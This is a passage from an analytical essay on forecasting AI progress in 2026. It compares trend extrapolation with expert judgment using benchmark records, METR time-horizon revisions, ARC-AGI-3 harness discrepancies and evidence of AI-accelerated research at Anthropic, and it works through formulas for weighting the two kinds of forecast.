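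Cotra also used the index to forecast FrontierMath scores. An index score of 169 corresponds to about 85% on the test's original problems, but she thought 80% more likely because she expected progress to slow near the top. The score had reached 94% by September, so her adjustment made the forecast slightly worse. Both figures were still much closer than an extrapolation from FrontierMath's own record. If the odds of a correct answer had risen by the same factor in 2026 as in 2025, the score would have reached 60–67%, depending on whether the starting point is OpenAI's 24% for o3 or Epoch AI's own 18.7%. The index did better because it drew on dozens of tests instead of one.

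Forecasters disagree about what the jump to 174 means. METR estimated in early November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call this acceleration "very unexpected". Until then, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only a 50% chance that AI would replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. Afterward, all of them expected this in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

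*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a blogger's running thread of comments, suggests a less dramatic explanation for the record's faster rise in 2026. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. On this view, each company sped up once, and the record rose faster because Anthropic took the lead after its own speed-up.

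Anthropic's best score rose from 150.0 in November 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, a rate of 23 points a year. Extending that trend to 9 November gives 172, two points below the actual score, while the industry-wide trend line was six points below it. This calculation is only suggestive because it uses two models, picked after the result was known. Still, the data available in summer may have supported a better trend forecast than the one everybody was using, though finding it would have required asking which company was about to take the lead.

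The same forecasters had already been adjusting in the right direction. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that they cut their estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, partly because new models had stayed on the fast trend. Both estimates were still longer than METR's fitted 89 days, or about three months. The forecasters moved only part of the way toward the trend, like participants in laboratory experiments who predict less growth than a rising series implies.

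Extending the trend line also leaves the hardest part of many forecasts to judgment. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) try to predict when a leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than give up AI coding. They point out that nobody knows what time horizon this would require, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. METR's results are a reason to worry about this, because models did worse on added tasks that require more judgment than on ordinary coding, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

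### Whether judgment did better where data were thin

If expert judgment has an early advantage over statistical models in forecasting AI, that advantage should be largest on questions with little or no trend to extend. The results can be interpreted in two ways.

On a favorable reading, the forecasts suggest that judgment helps most when data are scarce. FrontierMath and RE-Bench had almost no past data for a formula to use, yet the median forecasts of several hundred people were within one point of the actual result on FrontierMath and within 0.03 on RE-Bench. On the three tests with a few months of history, forecasters did no better than a crude trend. Cotra's upward revision of her time-horizon forecast also fits this reading, because she was reacting to what AI agents had built before METR could measure it.

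The unfavorable reading starts with questions about effects outside the laboratory, where data are thinnest. People underestimated revenue by almost half. They expected public concern about technology to rise about fivefold, when assuming no change would have been within about 0.2 points. They also did poorly on OpenAI's danger ratings, for which there was no trend at all:

| Would OpenAI raise its rating for... | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
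|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |

The average score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, from its ratings.) Three questions are far too few to show that forecasters had no skill, but Epoch AI thinks they did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate. If so, forecasters succeeded on tests by using trends and did poorly when they had none to use.

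The unfavorable reading seems somewhat stronger because it has more cases, including MATH in 2021 and open problems in mathematics, while the favorable one depends heavily on a FrontierMath median in which two errors offset each other. But questions about real-world effects differ from test questions in more than the amount of data, since revenue depends on customers and a danger rating depends on what a company decides to announce. These real-world questions could be harder for both people and formulas, and the simple rule did no better than people on revenue.

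The forecasters were also an unusual group, whom AI Digest recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their low revenue forecasts are more surprising given these views, which might be expected to make them overestimate AI's commercial success. Their general outlook made little difference to their scores. Those who expected such machines by 2030 scored slightly worse than the rest, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

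Most of these records do not compare judgment with a trend as the GDP studies do. Many respondents started from a recent score or growth rate and adjusted it, and Cotra's index forecast was the trend rounded down, so averaging such forecasts with the trend would do little to reduce error. The outcomes are also not independent, because the same few models set records on all the tests and the same surge in AI progress made nearly every forecast for 2026 too low. Adding a few months of extra progress to every trend would have beaten most of the experts in 2026, but it would have made the trend forecast for SWE-bench Verified worse in 2025.

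## Applying the evidence to new AI data: how much weight for trends and for experts

Anyone forecasting AI progress in 2027 can extend a trend or ask experts, most of whom underestimated progress in 2026. How much to trust either method depends partly on the newest results, which are released in stages and later revised, much as GDP figures are.

### How results for a new model arrive

The first scores for a new model usually come from its developer. In early September 2026, OpenAI reported in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules and goals the player has to work out. On 3 September, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, put the score at 62.7% in its own analysis, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

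The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles and controls what it can remember. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the 99.9% score came from a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that ARC Prize recorded both scores. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher one and gave no result for GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five metrics changed within three days of the launch.

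The same thing happened in November. Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 only with an adapted setup. On the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That is a gain of 7.6 points in two months on the standard harness. Mistakenly comparing September's standard score with November's headline score gives a gain of 37 points, while comparing September's headline score with November's standard score gives a fall of 30.

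Outside evaluators take longer. METR needs at least one to two weeks to estimate a model's time horizon and skips some models, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and METR added it on 3 February 2026. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 still had no estimate. This is AI's version of the ragged edge, but forecasters have no release calendar showing when the gaps will be filled.

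Selective access can also bias early expert opinion. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complains that enthusiasts got to try the model before its release and skeptics did not. Marcus is one of the skeptics, but the point is fair. If the developer gives early access only to enthusiasts, the average first impression will be too favorable.

### When the test changes

Flaws discovered in a benchmark can change how an old forecast should be judged. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Forecasters had predicted a best score of 88% for the end of 2025, but the actual best was 80.9%. Some of their error may have come from misjudging the benchmark rather than the models.

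Epoch AI had earlier doubted this explanation, because separate analyses put the error rate at only 5–10% and the many models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems. The 87% figure is weaker evidence if the models had seen the problems, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a faulty test that rejects all other correct answers.

The result for OSWorld, the test of simple computer tasks, also changed when Epoch AI corrected the best score for the end of 2025 from 66.3% to 72.6%. The correction doubled the error in the survey's median forecast of 60%, from 6.3 points too low to 12.6.

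METR's estimates have moved further. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. The table gives some results from its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | First estimate | Revised estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min (4.0 min to 16.1 min) | 3.6 min (1.6 min to 7.5 min) | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) | +55% |
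| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) | +11% |

The revised figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are well inside the original intervals, so forecasters who took those intervals seriously would have allowed for changes of this size. But the revisions also changed the trend. Estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 and raised the implied growth over a year from a factor of 4.6 to 6.9. A forecaster who combined old estimates for early models with new estimates for recent ones would get a trend that matches neither.

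Even the revised figures contain some judgment. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest.

The next correction came within weeks. Aigazine reported METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 14.5 hours, with an interval from six hours to nearly 98. On 3 March METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting that had penalized steep curves, and the estimate fell to 11 hours 59 minutes. When a model passes most of the available tasks, a curve that is too flat reaches 50% at too long a task length, which exaggerates the time horizon. METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks would have cut the estimate further, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

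The task set had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Understanding AI concluded from the Opus 4.6 result that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact. The measurements had become unreliable when forecasters most needed them, during a possible break in the trend.

### What company staff know, and what they want

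Staff at the leading AI companies have soft information because they use models months before anyone outside can, and those models can change the apparent trend. Adding unreleased models to the public ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes this to rule out the argument that Anthropic's Mythos models were a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate. A skeptic could still have argued that from public models alone.

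What companies publish depends on their interests. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research considerably but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was a factor of just under two. Anthropic considered a factor above two plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

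These interests are harder to correct for than the sales managers' habit of raising forecasts because they can bias reports in either direction. A company that wants investors has a reason to advertise rapid progress. One whose safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling has a reason to report slightly less than a doubling. Any company may also hide a successful method from competitors.

Staff may also give honest answers that outsiders misread. Anthropic employees informally reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive, which sounds incompatible with progress that is only twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how both could be true. Suppose that progress in algorithms depends equally on labor and on computing power for experiments:

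$$\text{progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labor} \times \text{compute}}$$

Making this progress two to three times as fast with the same computing power takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises the figure to about ten times, because researchers find the easiest ideas first and each new one takes more work.

The agreement between 10 and 12 is weak confirmation, since Cotra calls the calculation very uncertain and the reports are informal. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey at Anthropic and found that it provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR had found in its own research that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

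Kahneman and Klein's other condition, rapid and clear feedback, holds for test scores but not for economic effects. Someone who predicts a score can often check it within days of a release. But tests become obsolete quickly, so practice at predicting one may not help with the next. The winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24% to 91% in a year, and the organizers ended a contest format they had started only in 2024. Economic effects take years to appear, and even controlled trials can fail. METR's trial of how much AI speeds up software developers became unreliable as participants opted out. If those who gained most from AI were the least willing to work without it, the remaining sample would understate the benefit.

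### Signs of a break in 2026

The best evidence of a recent break in trend comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

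The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

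Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the conclusion is partly an expert judgment that outsiders have to take on trust. METR took no payment, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, its staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes confirmation bias less likely.

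dprkay (2026) read the same chart differently in *dprkay's Shortform*, finding that a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits the points quite well. If there was only a jump, the best guess for a year later is the new level plus a year's growth at the old rate, but if the slope also rose, the old rate will be too low every year. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic had a late version of OpenAI's 2024 speed-up, which would allow the faster rate to continue but give no reason to expect another acceleration.

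The second sign of a break is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes figures that OpenAI published for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity (roughly, the number of options a model is choosing between at each step) was falling by 2% a year and is now falling by 14%.

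The second slope is based on less than a year of models and has a plausible mundane explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes, as the default explanation rather than established fact, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the loss only caught up to where it would have been without the delay, and extending the steep line would overestimate future progress. Another year of data should help test this, since a catch-up should slow down.

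Even a lasting change in loss would not translate directly into test scores. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that pretraining loss does not measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Few outsiders can make such forecasts, because companies rarely publish their loss figures.

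Breaks in AI data are hard to confirm even in hindsight. Epoch AI looked for the 2024 acceleration in four metrics and found an acceleration in three. A single straight line was the best fit for the fourth, which is based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Scarce data from before the break also made any acceleration harder to detect.

### A worked combination

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the record on the Epoch index a year from now. The record is 174 and has been rising by 14 points a year, so the trend gives 188. A hypothetical expert panel predicts 194, a rise of 20 points, or about 1.4 times the old rate. That ratio happens to match METR's estimate for all developers together, but it isn't evidence for the estimate because the panel's forecast is invented.

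Assume also that the trend's errors have a standard deviation of 6 points and the panel's 8, with a correlation of 0.5. The variances are then 36 and 64 and the covariance is 24. By the usual formula, the panel's weight is

$$w = \frac{36 - 24}{36 + 64 - 2 \times 24} = \frac{12}{52} \approx 0.23$$

and the combined forecast is 188 + 0.23 × 6 ≈ 189.4. Its errors would have a standard deviation of about 5.8, hardly better than the trend's 6.

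Now suppose the signs of a break persuade the forecaster to double the trend's standard deviation to 12. With the same correlation, the covariance becomes 48, and

$$w = \frac{144 - 48}{144 + 64 - 2 \times 48} = \frac{96}{112} \approx 0.86$$

The combined forecast rises to 193.1, although the trend and panel forecasts are unchanged. The forecaster has only allowed for a larger possible error in the trend, which almost quadruples the panel's weight. The next table shows the results under other assumptions.

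| Trend's standard deviation | Panel's standard deviation | Correlation | Panel's weight | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 189.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 0 | 0.36 | 190.2 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.8 | −0.10 | 187.4 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 193.1 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 191.0 |
| 12 | 16 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 189.4 |

In the last row, the break also doubles the panel's errors, and the weight returns to its starting value. Experts should therefore get more weight after a break only if it increases their errors less than the trend's. In spring 2020, economists could read about the lockdowns, but in 2026 many AI experts learned about the acceleration at Anthropic from METR's report.

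A forecaster who is unsure whether a break has happened can assign it a probability. If that probability is 50% and a break would affect only the trend, the forecaster averages the two variances and the two covariances. The panel's weight is then 0.66 and the forecast is 192.0.

The formula also treats the trend as equally likely to be too high or too low, but the break that METR describes is an acceleration. If the whole industry's rate doubled, the index would reach 202, which is beyond both forecasts, so no weighted average of them could reach it. Someone who believes in that acceleration should refit or adjust the trend before averaging, just as GDPNow's users needed to take out the gold first.

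### Few comparable years and shared mistakes

A GDP forecaster can at least estimate these inputs. Jansen and de Winter had 60 quarters for each of seven countries, but their best weights still changed sharply in 2008. The Epoch index is less than two years old, so hardly any one-year forecasts of it can be checked against outcomes yet. With the first set of assumptions above, weights estimated from past errors would need 11 separate annual forecasts before they beat equal weights. By then the index will probably contain different tests.

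Forecasting three months ahead would produce four checks a year. That is worth doing, but an expert who predicts the next release well may have no special insight into the following year, and one new model can determine the results of several checks at once.

Adding experts does not help much if they make the same mistakes. If each expert's errors have a standard deviation of σ and any two experts' errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of *N* experts has an error variance of

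$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right)$$

If a single expert's error has a standard deviation of 9 points (σ = 9) and experts' errors correlate with one another at 0.8 (*r* = 0.8), the average of a panel of 20 has a standard deviation of 8.10 points, and that of a panel of a thousand still has 8.05. The 0.8 is invented, but a high correlation seems realistic. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, which was too low, as were most published forecasts for the year. Experts read the same charts and one another's posts, and many of them start from the trend. Their errors may therefore also correlate with the trend's errors at more than 0.5, which in calm times would push the experts' weight toward zero.

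For the Epoch index at the end of 2026, a weight of about one half on a good expert panel seems defensible. A weight of 0.23 would be too low given the strong evidence of a break, and 0.86 would be too high given the experts' poor recent record. There is also no history from which to estimate weights, and equal weights do not require one. This is a judgment, and someone who thinks the experts have learned from 2026 could reasonably choose a higher weight.

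### Revenue and other effects of deployment

A weighting of trends and expert judgment that suits test scores may not suit revenue. Revenue figures come from company announcements and press reports, and are often months old when forecasters see them. Experts may help most by supplying the correct starting figure, which would have removed about half of the error in the 2025 survey, measured as a ratio.

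An expert may also know when to split a total into its parts. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased.

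Suppose one company has revenue of 70 that grows 3.5-fold each year, and another has revenue of 30 that grows tenfold. Their total grows by a factor of 5.45 in the first year and 7.1 in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Applying the first year's growth factor to both years gives a total of 2,970, while forecasting the companies separately gives about 3,860. Once someone thinks to separate the companies, a simple model can make this forecast as well as a person can. It is harder to forecast whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold when it already makes up most of the total, and judgment about customers, competitors and computing capacity might help there.

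For effects such as productivity, there is often no consistent series from which to estimate a trend or its errors, so the weighting formula can't be used. Experts' poor record on revenue and public concern also gives little reason to rely on them alone. It is probably safer to start from no change, or from the growth of an earlier technology, and use a wide range.

The data on revenue should improve, because Anthropic has filed to go public and listed US companies must publish quarterly accounts. If the first accounts appeared in early 2027, there would be about 16 sets by the end of 2030, still fewer than the 23 quarters that gave the Atlanta Fed such wide confidence bands.
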